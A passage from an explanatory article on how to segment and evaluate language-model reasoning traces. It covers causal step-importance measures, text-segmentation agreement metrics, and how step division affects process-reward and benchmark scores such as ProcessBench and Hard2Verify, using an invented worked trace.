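Removing a sentence also doesn't reliably remove its idea. If the model doesn't write "n² + n = n(n+1)" in paragraph 4, it may write it two lines later, and the score will then be low even if every successful solution needs the factoring. To account for this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, count how many times they have to resample before the idea stops reappearing, and measure the effect of removing it only in rollouts where nothing similar appears later.

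The second measure is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it has a selection problem. If a competent solution almost always uses factoring, the model may already have been confused for other reasons in the few rollouts without it. Macar and colleagues also draw their main evidence from scenarios in which a model decides how to act and has no proof to follow, so their effect sizes may not carry over to mathematics.

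### Changing the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, edit the trace instead. They treat each sentence as a step and add a random offset between −3 and 3 to its numbers, or remove the sentence if it has none. They then have the model answer immediately and record its confidence in the answer it originally gave after the full trace.

They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the two effects:

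TTS = ½(|E_intact| + |E_altered|)

Each E is the model's confidence with the original step minus its confidence with the altered one. E_intact shows whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are correct, and E_altered shows whether it can lead the model to the answer even when they are wrong. The next table gives invented values for paragraph 9.

| Earlier steps | Paragraph 9 | Confidence in 66 |
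|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | 0.99 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.93 |
| Altered | Original | 0.90 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.04 |

E_intact is only 0.06, because the model can add 33 and 33 itself. E_altered is 0.86, because the original step contains 66 and the model can copy it. The TTS is 0.46, so the most routine step in the solution scores very highly.

Most real steps score far lower. On AIME problems, steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged around 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, these made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

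"Decorative" is probably too strong for many of these steps. The model has to answer right after the step, so an early step can score highly only if the model can already reach the answer from there. After paragraph 4, it would have little chance of producing 66 whether the factoring was right or wrong, so the score would be near zero. Bogdan and colleagues make the same objection to forced answers in general. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, and they describe their measure as an approximation that may miss some causal routes.

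Editing numbers can also mislead because a model may ignore an altered number that is obviously wrong, even if it would have used the original. Macar and colleagues found a similar effect with inserted text. Text the model would not plausibly have written itself had smaller and less stable effects than text it had generated in context. In one scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

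The pruning results are better evidence that models don't need all of this text. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. But if the high-scoring steps often state the answer, as paragraph 9 does, the model may have just copied it.

After training on 300 pruned traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its 88% accuracy on MATH, while its average output length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.

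### Where the criteria disagree

The table compares the likely results for the four steps. The last two rows are guesses because the trace is invented and nobody can resample it.

| Criterion | Factoring (4) | Divisibility (6) | Addition (9) | Check (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent adult would not supply it | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Later steps use it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annotators see progress | Yes | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
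| It raises the likelihood of 66 | Shares a gain of 3 | Shares a gain of 3 | Shares a gain of 1.9 | No |
| Replacing it changes the answer | If the model often misses it | If the model often misses it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Changing its numbers changes the answer | Probably not | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |

The first three criteria apply to the written argument, and the last two apply to the model that wrote it. The two groups can give different results for the same step because the written trace need not match the model's internal computation. The parity argument in paragraph 5 is the clearest example. A model that has already taken parity into account internally would answer 66 with or without that sentence, so the sentence would count as unimportant in a causal test, but a mathematician would mark its absence as a gap.

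A word can also raise a model's potential even though it has no mathematical content and no proof checker would credit it. Bachmann and colleagues found a trace in which Qwen2.5-7B's potential rose sharply at the word "corresponding". They suggest that the word led the model to state concrete values instead of continuing with unnecessary calculations.

Someone grading a proof should therefore rely on the reader and the dependency graph, and should not excuse a missing step because the model got the answer anyway. Someone investigating why a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others needs rollouts. Likelihood gains are most useful for shortening traces when the correct answer is known.

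### The dispute over verification

Verification steps score poorly on most of these tests. A successful check derives nothing new, no later step has to use it, and it produces no likelihood gain if the model was already confident. CoTJudger's shortest paths leave out successful checks for similar reasons, and Kang and colleagues found that most of the reflections they studied only confirmed the existing answer.

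Models also sometimes fail to use their own checks. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the steps before a correct check and then had the model answer. In one example, the model followed the check and gave the right answer, but in another it repeated the error from the altered steps. By changing the model's internal activations so that it used the check more, they recovered up to about 51% of the cases where it had failed to use a correct check.

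However, a check can expose an error. In the binary-digits example, the model rechecked the conversion because its new answer of 19 conflicted with its earlier answer of 20. It then found that the first method had counted leading zeros. A graph that kept only the derivation of 19 would omit the explanation of why 20 was wrong.

The watermark formula can also give too little credit to such a correction. Suppose the log-probability of 66 reaches −0.1, falls to −6 when mistaken reasoning leads the model to 65, and returns to −0.1 after a check. The check restores the correct answer but gets no credit, because the log-probability does not exceed its previous maximum.

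Even a check that changes nothing can justify more confidence. Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time. A check always passes when the answer is right, and passes 25% of the time when it is wrong. After a pass, the probability that the answer is right is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 94%

Passing the check removed more than two thirds of the doubt, although the answer did not change. A passed check is stronger evidence the more likely it was to fail if the answer was wrong. Paragraph 10 is therefore good evidence against a wrong rule in paragraph 6, but no evidence against a miscount.

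Most causal measurements are poorly suited to detecting the value of checks that confirm an answer. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of rollouts, and many confirming checks occur after that point. Their finding that calculations matter less than planning is therefore little evidence about late verification. They did find that checking sentences receive a lot of attention from receiver heads, which are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. But attention doesn't prove influence, and they acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace affects this result.

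An evaluator can handle the dispute by scoring derivation and verification separately. A check would then get credit only for verification, and only if it tests something that could have been wrong.

### When algebra is more than routine

Most algebra in a trace only carries out a decision the model has already made, and a competent reader could fill it in. Algebra is substantive when it puts an expression in a form that lets the model use a fact it couldn't apply before. Paragraph 4 is substantive because it rewrites n² + n, whose divisibility isn't obvious, as n(n+1), a product of consecutive integers. Paragraphs 5 and 6 both depend on this.

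Bachmann and colleagues give a more striking example from the 1989 AIME, which asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. With n = 28, the expression under the root is n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1. Multiplying the outer pair gives n² + 3n, and multiplying the inner pair gives n² + 3n + 2. If m stands for the number halfway between them, n² + 3n + 1, the whole expression becomes

(m − 1)(m + 1) + 1 = m²

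The answer is therefore m = 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. Every line is elementary, but little of the problem remains once someone has thought to pair the factors and substitute m.

It also matters whether the step involved a real choice. The model could have written n² + n as (n + ½)² − ¼, which is correct and is the natural form for finding the expression's minimum, but doesn't help with divisibility by 6. A grader who checks only that each line follows from the last would give this rewrite the same mark as the one the model chose.

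An evaluator shouldn't merge an algebraic step into the surrounding calculation if the step is valid only under a condition, even if it looks routine. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x is valid only when x ≠ 0. It gives x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0, so a sound solution has to deal with that case.

Finally, a particular model can tend to fail at a calculation that is routine for people, as in Bachmann and colleagues' substitution example. Evaluators need to treat that calculation as a separate step to find the model's errors, but they don't need to when judging the quality of the argument.

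## Comparing two segmentations of the same trace

An error rate per step means little if a second annotator would have divided the trace in different places. Checking this requires having two people, or a person and a program, divide the same trace and then comparing their boundaries. Most measures for this comparison come from researchers who divide news articles and novels into topics and have worked on the problem since the 1990s.

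### Two annotators and eleven paragraphs

Suppose annotators A and B both divide the invented trace, cutting only between paragraphs:

```
A   1 | 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9 | 10 | 11
B   1 | 2 | 3 4 5 6 | 7 8 9 | 10 11
```

A cuts after paragraphs 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10, and B cuts after 1, 2, 6 and 9, so they share three cuts. With A's version as the reference, the three basic measures are:

- **Precision**, the share of B's cuts that A also made: 3/4 = 0.75.
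- **Recall**, the share of A's cuts that B also made: 3/5 = 0.60.
- **F1**, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.67.

If B's segmentation were the reference, precision and recall would swap and F1 would stay the same. This makes F1 convenient, since there is often no good reason to prefer one annotator. In *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, Fournier and Inkpen (2012) advise against treating any one person's segmentation as correct, because people who segment text often agree poorly.

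F1 ignores the places that both annotators left uncut, whereas raw agreement counts them. Eleven paragraphs have ten gaps between them. Both annotators cut at three of these gaps and neither cut at four, so they agree on 7 out of 10. Some of that is luck. A cuts at half of the gaps and B at 40% of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Cohen's kappa is then

κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40

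Raw agreement and kappa depend on which positions count as possible boundaries. The invented trace has roughly a hundred words. If the annotators could have cut after any word and had made the same cuts, they would also have agreed on about 90 more gaps where nobody would think of cutting. Raw agreement would rise to 97% and kappa to about 0.65, while F1 would stay at 0.67. A kappa for boundaries is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report where cuts were allowed.

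### The near miss at paragraph 3

A and B disagree about three gaps, but two of these disagreements have the same cause. Paragraph 3, "That is slow. Factor instead", ends the old attempt and starts the new one. A grouped it with the list before it and B grouped it with the factoring after it, and each was half right. Precision, recall and kappa count this as two errors, a cut that B missed and one that B added.

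The simplest remedy is a tolerance that lets two cuts match if they are at most one position apart. B's cut after 2 then matches A's cut after 3, which raises precision to 4/4, recall to 4/5 and F1 to 0.89. Each cut can match only one other cut. Without this rule, B's cut after 9 could match A's cuts after both 9 and 10, and F1 would be 1.00 even though B never separated the check from the answer. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026) applies the same rule when scoring programs that find where a text switches between human and machine authorship.

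A tolerance of one position is very lenient when segments are only two paragraphs long. If a third annotator, C, cut after 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, exactly the gaps where A did not cut, the kappa between A and C would be −1, the lowest possible value. With the tolerance, however, four of C's five cuts would be matched to cuts by A, and F1 would be 0.80.

A smaller unit would work better here. If A and B could cut between sentences, both would probably cut in the middle of paragraph 3. The only remaining difference would be A's cut after 10, so F1 would be 0.89 without any tolerance and kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.81. Most of the apparent disagreement came from forcing both people to cut at paragraph breaks. Sometimes even sentences are too large. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the graph scheme of that name, splits a sentence when its clauses have different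 functions, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check."

### Sliding a window over the text

Topic researchers wanted a measure that forgave near misses by degrees. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty (1997), in *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models*, proposed one based on pairs of sentences. If two people segment a text in the same way, they should agree on whether any two sentences belong together. The simplified version, Pk, looks only at pairs that are k units apart:

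Pk = (1/(N − k)) Σ [same_A(i, i+k) ≠ same_B(i, i+k)]

N is the number of units, and same_A(i, i+k) records whether units i and i+k are in the same segment in A's version. The bracket is 1 when A and B disagree about that pair and 0 when they agree, so 0 is the best score. By convention, k is half the average segment length in the reference.

With k = 2, the invented trace has nine pairs, from paragraphs 1 and 3 to paragraphs 9 and 11. A and B differ on only one of them, paragraphs 3 and 5, so Pk is 1/9. Both put paragraphs 9 and 11 in different segments, although A has two cuts between them and B has one. The cut after paragraph 10 that B lacks therefore does not raise Pk.

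*A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) identifies this as one of five problems with Pk. Another is that Pk penalizes missing boundaries more than extra ones. In one simulation with a text of 1,000 segments, Pk was 0.245 when each boundary had a 50% chance of being missed, and 0.128 when each segment had a 50% chance of gaining a false boundary.

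Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts the cuts in each window:

WindowDiff = (1/(N − k)) Σ [b_A(i, i+k) ≠ b_B(i, i+k)]

Here b_A(i, i+k) is the number of A's cuts between units i and i+k. In the same simulation the measure gave 0.245 and 0.240, so it penalizes the two kinds of error almost equally. For A and B it gives 3/9, because the counts differ in the windows from 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 9 to 11.

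The near miss at paragraph 3 accounts for two of those windows and the missing cut after 10 for only one, which is the opposite of what the measure should do. There are two reasons:

- A near miss that is off by one position usually affects two windows, and a complete miss affects k. With k = 2, WindowDiff can't forgive anything. With segments of ten units and k = 5, the same near miss would cost two windows and a complete miss five.
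- Fewer windows cover the ends of a text. A cut in the middle of the invented trace falls in two windows, but the one after paragraph 10 falls only in the last.

The second bias is unfortunate for reasoning traces, where the last few boundaries often separate the solution, the check and the answer.

The window size, k, also causes confusion. Half of A's average segment length is 0.92 paragraphs, so the usual rule gives k = 1 for the invented trace. WindowDiff is then the share of gaps where A and B disagree, 3/10. Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, points out that k has to be a whole number but nobody specified how to round it. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* gives two versions of WindowDiff, one that rounds k to the nearest whole number and an inherited one that rounds it down. Fournier also notes that the score can change when the two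 segmentations swap roles, because k comes from the reference.

### Boundary similarity

Fournier's own measure dispenses with windows. It pairs up the cuts in the two versions and asks how good each pair is. An exact match counts fully, a cut without a partner counts for nothing, and a near miss gets partial credit:

boundary similarity = 1 − (a + w·t) / (a + t + m)

In this formula, m is the number of exact matches, t the number of near misses, a the number of cuts without a partner, and w the penalty for a near miss. A and B have three exact matches, one near miss and one cut without a partner. If adjacent positions count as a near miss with w = ½, the score is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.70. Fournier's worked examples imply that penalty, but his formula as printed gives w = 1 here, which lowers the score to 0.60. Anyone who reports boundary similarity should therefore state the penalty.

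He uses an eleven-line excerpt from Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" to show the difference from WindowDiff. The reference segmentation has two cuts. The table shows 1 minus WindowDiff, so higher is better in both columns.

| Error in the second segmentation | 1 − WindowDiff | Boundary similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One cut is a line too early | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| One extra cut | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| One cut missing | 0.78 | 0.50 |
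| A cluster of extra cuts | 0.67 | 0.50 |

WindowDiff does not distinguish between the first three, while boundary similarity ranks them sensibly. Boundary similarity is also less likely to overstate agreement than F1 with a tolerance. For A and C, which share no cuts, it gives 0.33, while F1 with a tolerance gives 0.80.

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Fournier recommends also reporting how human and random segmentations of the same text score. When students divided Wilkie Collins's novel *The Moonstone* by topic, human segmentations averaged 0.53, random ones 0.26, and the best of three programs 0.37. Measured agreement also depended heavily on the choice of measure. An older measure that Fournier had helped to design divides the number of errors by the number of possible boundaries, which means that long uncut stretches raise the score. For five groups of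 students, agreement coefficients based on this measure were between 0.83 and 0.94, which looks excellent, while those based on boundary similarity were between 0.18 and 0.40.

The next table collects the results for A and B.

| Measure | Score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, with A as reference | 0.75 | 1 |
| Recall, with A as reference | 0.60 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| F1 with a tolerance of one position | 0.89 | 1 |
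| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 1 |
| Pk, window of 2 | 0.11 | 0 |
| WindowDiff, window of 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Boundary similarity | 0.70 | 1 |

The same two segmentations could be described as nearly identical or only moderately similar, depending on which row of the table is used. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation*, a 2024 survey, found that Pk, WindowDiff and F1 were the most widely used metrics, and suggested adding boundary similarity or replacing Pk with it. For reasoning traces, the most informative combination is probably boundary similarity with precision and recall, because precision and recall also show whether one annotator divides the trace more finely than the other.

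None of these measures depends on what the paragraphs contain. B lacks the cut after paragraph 10, so the check and the answer are in one step, which does little harm. If B lacked the cut after paragraph 9 instead, the count and the check would be in one step and receive a single verdict, but F1 and boundary similarity would be the same.

### How well people agree on steps

Dannath, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025), in *What is a Step?*, studied how people divide a solution into steps when nobody tells them what a step is. They recorded students writing short Python programs, keystroke by keystroke, and asked six experienced student programmers to replay 44 of the recordings and mark each point where the student had completed "a small chunk of their process towards the correct solution". Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.55 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.7.

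They then compared the marks with eight automatic methods. Accuracy was almost useless because 92% of the positions were not step boundaries, so a program that never marked a step would have been 92% accurate, better than half of the methods. The best rule by F1 was to mark a step whenever the student completed a line of code (0.73), followed by marking changes to the program's control flow (0.60) and marking actions such as running the program (0.56).

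Five of the six annotators put completing a subtask among their three most important signs of a step, and none put changes to lines there. In a short beginner's program, finishing a line often finishes a subtask too, so the line rule and the annotators' own account may both be right. The line rule fitted less well for the group with harder tasks (F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the other group), but that group's annotators were also more experienced.

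It is possible to check whether 0.73 is a good score. If two annotators place about the same number of cuts, and r is the share of possible positions with a cut, then

κ = (F1 − r) / (1 − r)

With κ = 0.7 and r = 0.08, the annotators' F1 against each other would be about 0.72, so the line rule agreed with people roughly as well as they agreed among themselves. The scoring favored the rule somewhat, because Dannath and colleagues allowed it to be off by one keystroke snapshot and didn't require one-to-one matching, though they report that removing the allowance changed most scores only slightly.

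These were programs written by students, whereas a language model's trace is mostly prose, and the model can't go back and edit a line. There are very few measurements of human agreement on boundaries in model traces. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that empirical validation of segmentation strategies "remains limited" and splits at blank lines because that is common practice.

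Guo and colleagues report the clearest figure. Their three annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on where to place boundaries in DeepSeek-R1's answers to factual questions. This is encouraging, but their description of the annotation omits the unit and the number of traces that more than one person marked. They also say that agreement was lower on questions requiring several facts, but don't give the figure.

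Their kappa of 0.78 also seems low given their classifier's boundary F1 of 94.2%. By the formula above, it corresponds to an F1 between annotators of about 0.78 if every token is a possible boundary, and about 0.82 if only sentence ends are. The classifier would then match the reference much better than one annotator matches another. This could happen if Guo and colleagues allowed near misses when scoring the classifier, or if the reference merged several annotators' marks. Whatever the reason, the 94.2% doesn't mean that people would accept 94% of the classifier's boundaries.

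Other studies check their boundaries in weaker ways. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares its rule-based parser with GPT-5 Mini and reports 91.5% agreement on traces from one 7B model. If both programs tend to cut at words such as "therefore", they can agree on a boundary that a person would reject. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) checks whether the number of extracted steps equals the number of step markers in the output, and adds a manual spot check. The spot check is necessary because the counts can match even when the boundaries are wrong. A and C, for example, both made five cuts, all in different places.

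### Agreement on labels is a separate question

Many more studies report how well annotators agree on what each step does. In *ReasoningFlow*, pairs of annotators labelled 31 traces and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.885 for the type of each step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is very high, but one of the researchers had already divided the traces, so everyone labelled the same segments. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, of 0.76 for labels on steps that a program had already cut. ThinkARM also reports label agreement on sentences fixed in advance.

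Label agreement on fixed segments doesn't measure agreement about boundaries, because the annotators never chose any. Suppose A and B received the eleven paragraphs as fixed segments and agreed perfectly on their labels. If they divided the trace themselves, their boundaries would still differ, with a kappa of 0.40. Both might even think the fixed segments were badly divided. High label agreement shows only that people can apply the categories consistently to those segments.

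High agreement on sentence labels does not guarantee high agreement on boundaries, even when segments are formed by joining neighbouring sentences with the same label. Suppose a trace of 100 sentences has ten such segments, and therefore nine boundaries. If a second annotator labels 95 of the sentences identically but differs on five isolated ones in the middle of segments, each difference adds two boundaries. Label agreement is 95%, but the second version has 19 boundaries, and boundary F1 is only 0.64.

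Studies of other material confirm that two segmentations can agree more closely on labels than on boundaries, or the reverse. In *TutorTrace* (2026), annotators watched recordings of people learning to program with an AI assistant. They generally agreed on what the learner was doing, but their start and end times for each activity differed by 2.3 seconds on average. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person repeatedly divided three Sumerian myths into narrative functions. Between 47% and 78% of the boundaries in one attempt fell exactly on a boundary in another, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29.

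To measure agreement on boundaries, researchers have to give annotators unsegmented text. In *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026), three annotators independently divided transcribed interviews into clauses. For this stage alone, the study reports a mean boundary similarity and a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 each. Clauses are easier to recognize than steps in an argument, so annotators would probably agree less on where to divide reasoning traces.

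## How the choice of steps changes evaluation results

Two evaluators who agree about every error in a trace can still give it different scores if they divide it into steps at different places. Some of the difference arises because most ways of combining step scores depend on the number of steps.

### From step scores to one score

Suppose a process reward model gives every step of a solution a score of 0.95, and an evaluator multiplies the step scores to get an overall score. The solution gets 0.74 if it is divided into six steps and 0.57 if it is divided into eleven. With a pass mark of 0.6, the same text passes or fails depending on how it is divided. A difference of this size in step count is realistic, because Xiong and colleagues' 1.5B model averaged 9.6 steps under the blank-line rule and 6.0 when it marked its own steps.

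The evaluator could also take the lowest score, the mean or the last score. The table shows how the results of the first three options change as the number of steps grows. The third column assumes that the model gives a sound step a very low score 2% of the time, independently for each step. The fourth assumes that one step is bad and scores 0.10, while the rest score 0.95.

| Steps | Product, if every step scores 0.95 | Chance that a sound solution has a very low lowest score | Mean, if one step scores 0.10 |
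|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 20% | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.0005 | 95% | 0.94 |

Dividing a trace into smaller steps lowers its overall score when that score is the product of the step scores or the lowest of them. It raises the overall score when that score is the mean, because one bad step lowers the mean less among 150 steps than among six.

Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is right, given that the earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is right, which shouldn't depend on how the solution is divided. A consistent scorer would give the six larger steps about 0.91 each, so the product would be 0.57 with either division. But a model trained on steps of one size won't necessarily adjust its scores this way for steps of another size.

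Multiplication isn't suitable for step scores trained on rollouts. Each score already includes any doubt about the earlier steps, so the product counts that doubt again at every step.

The last score depends on what the last step contains, but not directly on the number of steps. In the invented trace, the last step could be "The answer is 66" alone or the answer together with the check.

A judge is also more likely to locate an error by luck when a solution is divided into fewer steps. If a solution has one error, a random guess finds it one time in six with six steps, one time in eleven with eleven, and less than 1% of the time with 150.

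### One miscount, six error rates

Suppose the model had miscounted in paragraph 8 of the invented trace and written "2, 5, ..., 98 gives 32 more". Paragraph 9 would then read "33 + 32 = 65" and paragraph 11 would read "The answer is 65". The check in paragraph 10 would be unchanged and would still pass.

The number of wrong steps depends on how the evaluator treats everything after the miscount. In the table, the six steps are paragraphs 1, 2, 3–6, 7–9, 10 and 11.

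| What counts as wrong | Wrong paragraphs | Error rate with 11 steps | Error rate with 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first wrong step | 8 | 9% | 17% |
| Every step built on an error | 8, 9, 11 | 27% | 33% |
| Every step from the first error onward | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 36% | 50% |

One mistake can therefore produce an error rate from 9% to 50%. Each rule is defensible. The addition in paragraph 9 is correct, so a teacher might give credit for it, but its result is useless for the problem. Counting every step built on an error requires knowing which steps depend on which, for example that paragraph 10 doesn't depend on paragraph 8. The last rule, which Uesato and colleagues used, avoids that work but marks a valid check as wrong.

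Asking a judge only to locate the first error avoids this dispute, because the first error is in paragraph 8 under all three rules. But the division into steps can still change whether the judge's answer counts as correct. A judge that places the error in paragraph 9 is wrong if each paragraph is a step and right if paragraphs 7 to 9 are one step.

### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Benchmarks remove some of this variation by giving every judge the same steps and the same rule. In ProcessBench, a judge reads a solution and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Human annotators marked the first errors. The questions come from two easier datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and two harder ones, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

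The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawless solutions that the judge accepts, and b is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the exact step with the error. A judge that never reports an error has a = 100% and b = 0%. The ordinary average of a and b would be 50%, but the judge's F1 is 0.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a harder benchmark in which people labelled every step. They prepared it as follows:

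1. Collect 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam.
2. Have GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem, with a prompt that asks for a stepwise proof in the style of an exam answer.
3. Discard unsuitable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps. This left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.
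4. Have mathematically trained annotators label each step, with the official solutions for reference and three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours.

A step is wrong if it contains a mistake, follows from an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification. In the miscounted trace, paragraphs 8, 9 and 11 would all be wrong. The annotators labelled 42% of the steps wrong, and would have labelled fewer wrong if they had counted only new mistakes.

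The steps come from finished proofs written to a prompt, so they are probably much cleaner than the steps in a raw reasoning trace. The benchmark also excludes solutions with a few dense steps, so it gives little information about how judges handle coarse cuts.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is free of errors, and finding the first error. They scored all three with the same kind of F1. They identified the first error both by asking the judge for the step's number directly and by taking the first step it marked wrong when labelling every step.

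| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges' abilities. But they show how much the task matters when the steps stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8 points higher than gpt-oss-120B at labelling every step but 8 points lower at naming the first error. Taking the first error from the step labels raised gpt-oss-20B's score by 12 points and lowered Seed-OSS-36B's by almost as much. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling each step makes a judge check more closely,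 which helps strong judges and can hurt weak ones.

Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of only 2.5, while its two accuracies averaged 49.4%. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of flawless solutions, and that its very low score came from locating the error in only about 1% of flawed ones. Other weak judges also marked nearly every step correct.

Pandit and colleagues compare the scores for finding the first error with random guessing, which they set at 50. That baseline suits a yes-or-no question but is far too high here. Suppose a judge reports no error half the time and otherwise picks one of n steps at random. Its accuracy is 1/2 on flawless solutions and 1/(2n) on flawed ones, so

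F1 = 1 / (n + 1)

Solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps, so random guessing would score about 10. An informed guesser would do somewhat better, because errors tend to appear a few steps in. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, well above random guessing, although Hard2Verify describes it as significantly below.

The same model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Harder problems and subtler errors probably explain much of the drop on Hard2Verify, but Hard2Verify also has a stricter standard for justification and uses different steps, and comparing the two scores can't show how much each difference matters. DeltaBench requires models to find every flawed section of a long trace, so its scores aren't comparable with those from either benchmark.

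Comparing the models that wrote the solutions is even harder, because each model chose its own step size. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and had the smallest share of correct ones. More than half of its steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. The number of fully correct solutions is a safer basis for comparing models, because dividing a solution into different steps doesn't add or remove errors.

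### Where an error starts and where it shows

First-error scoring assumes that a judge rejects the step where the reasoning went wrong. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that judges often work forward through a solution and reject a later step instead. A mistake can look plausible at first and become visible only through its consequences.

For example, suppose paragraph 6 of the original invented trace had given the wrong rule, "n ≡ 0 or 1 mod 3". A judge might overlook the error and accept the multiples of 3 in paragraph 7. Paragraph 8 counts 2, 5, ..., 98, which all leave a remainder of 2 and so contradict the rule the judge just accepted. The judge rejects paragraph 8, although its numbers are right for the original problem. A first-error benchmark gives no credit for this rejection, even though the contradiction is real.

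Wang and colleagues define two tests for each step i:

- I_i is 1 if the problem and the accepted earlier steps support step i, and 0 otherwise.
- O_i is 1 if step i is a valid basis for step i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The last step has no such test.

A judge that only works forward stops at the first step that fails the I test. A judge with both tests stops at the first step that fails either:

τ_seq = min{i : I_i = 0}

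τ_exp = min{i : I_i = 0 or O_i = 0}

They prove that τ_exp is never later than τ_seq and is sometimes earlier. They also prove that no method based only on the I tests can find τ_exp in every trace. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, and although they show that such cases exist, they don't show how common those cases are. Neither index necessarily marks where the error began, because the failing step may have inherited its problem from earlier in the trace.

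The O test compares only neighbouring steps, so its usefulness depends on where the trace is divided. With one paragraph per step, the wrong rule in paragraph 6 is compatible with paragraph 7, so the test finds no contradiction until paragraph 8. If paragraphs 3–6 form one step and paragraphs 7–9 form the next, the rule and the count that contradicts it are in neighbouring steps, and the test can flag the step where the error began.

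Larger steps can also cause false alarms when the judge misses a link inside one of them. Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, therefore divides the two neighbouring steps more finely whenever the tests disagree, and checks them again. If the mismatch disappears, PRO attributes it to the coarse division. Otherwise, it uses that location as a clue, has a language model propose origins from the whole trace, and compares them using rewritten steps.

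An evaluator could also record how far a judge's answer was from the marked error. If the error is in paragraph 6, rejecting paragraph 8 is a better result than rejecting paragraph 1, but exact matching counts both as wrong.

### A reproduction with different steps

There is little evidence about how segmentation affects real results. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) provides some of it by reproducing a finding about when models answer correctly. Cochran publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs.

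The original study, *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026), stopped a model after each step and sampled five short continuations. It calculated the entropy of their final answers, which is higher when the answers differ more. Responses were more often correct when the entropy never rose from one step to the next. The study split responses at "Step N:" markers, or at line breaks or between sentences when there were no markers.

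Cochran split at blank lines instead and allowed at most eight pieces, putting any remaining text in the last one. He ran four open-weight models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the 500 problems in MATH-500. He excluded responses that had fewer than two points with a readable answer. The table gives the results for GSM8K.

| Model | Responses excluded | Median points per response | Responses whose entropy never rose |
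|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.0% | 3 | 69.3% |
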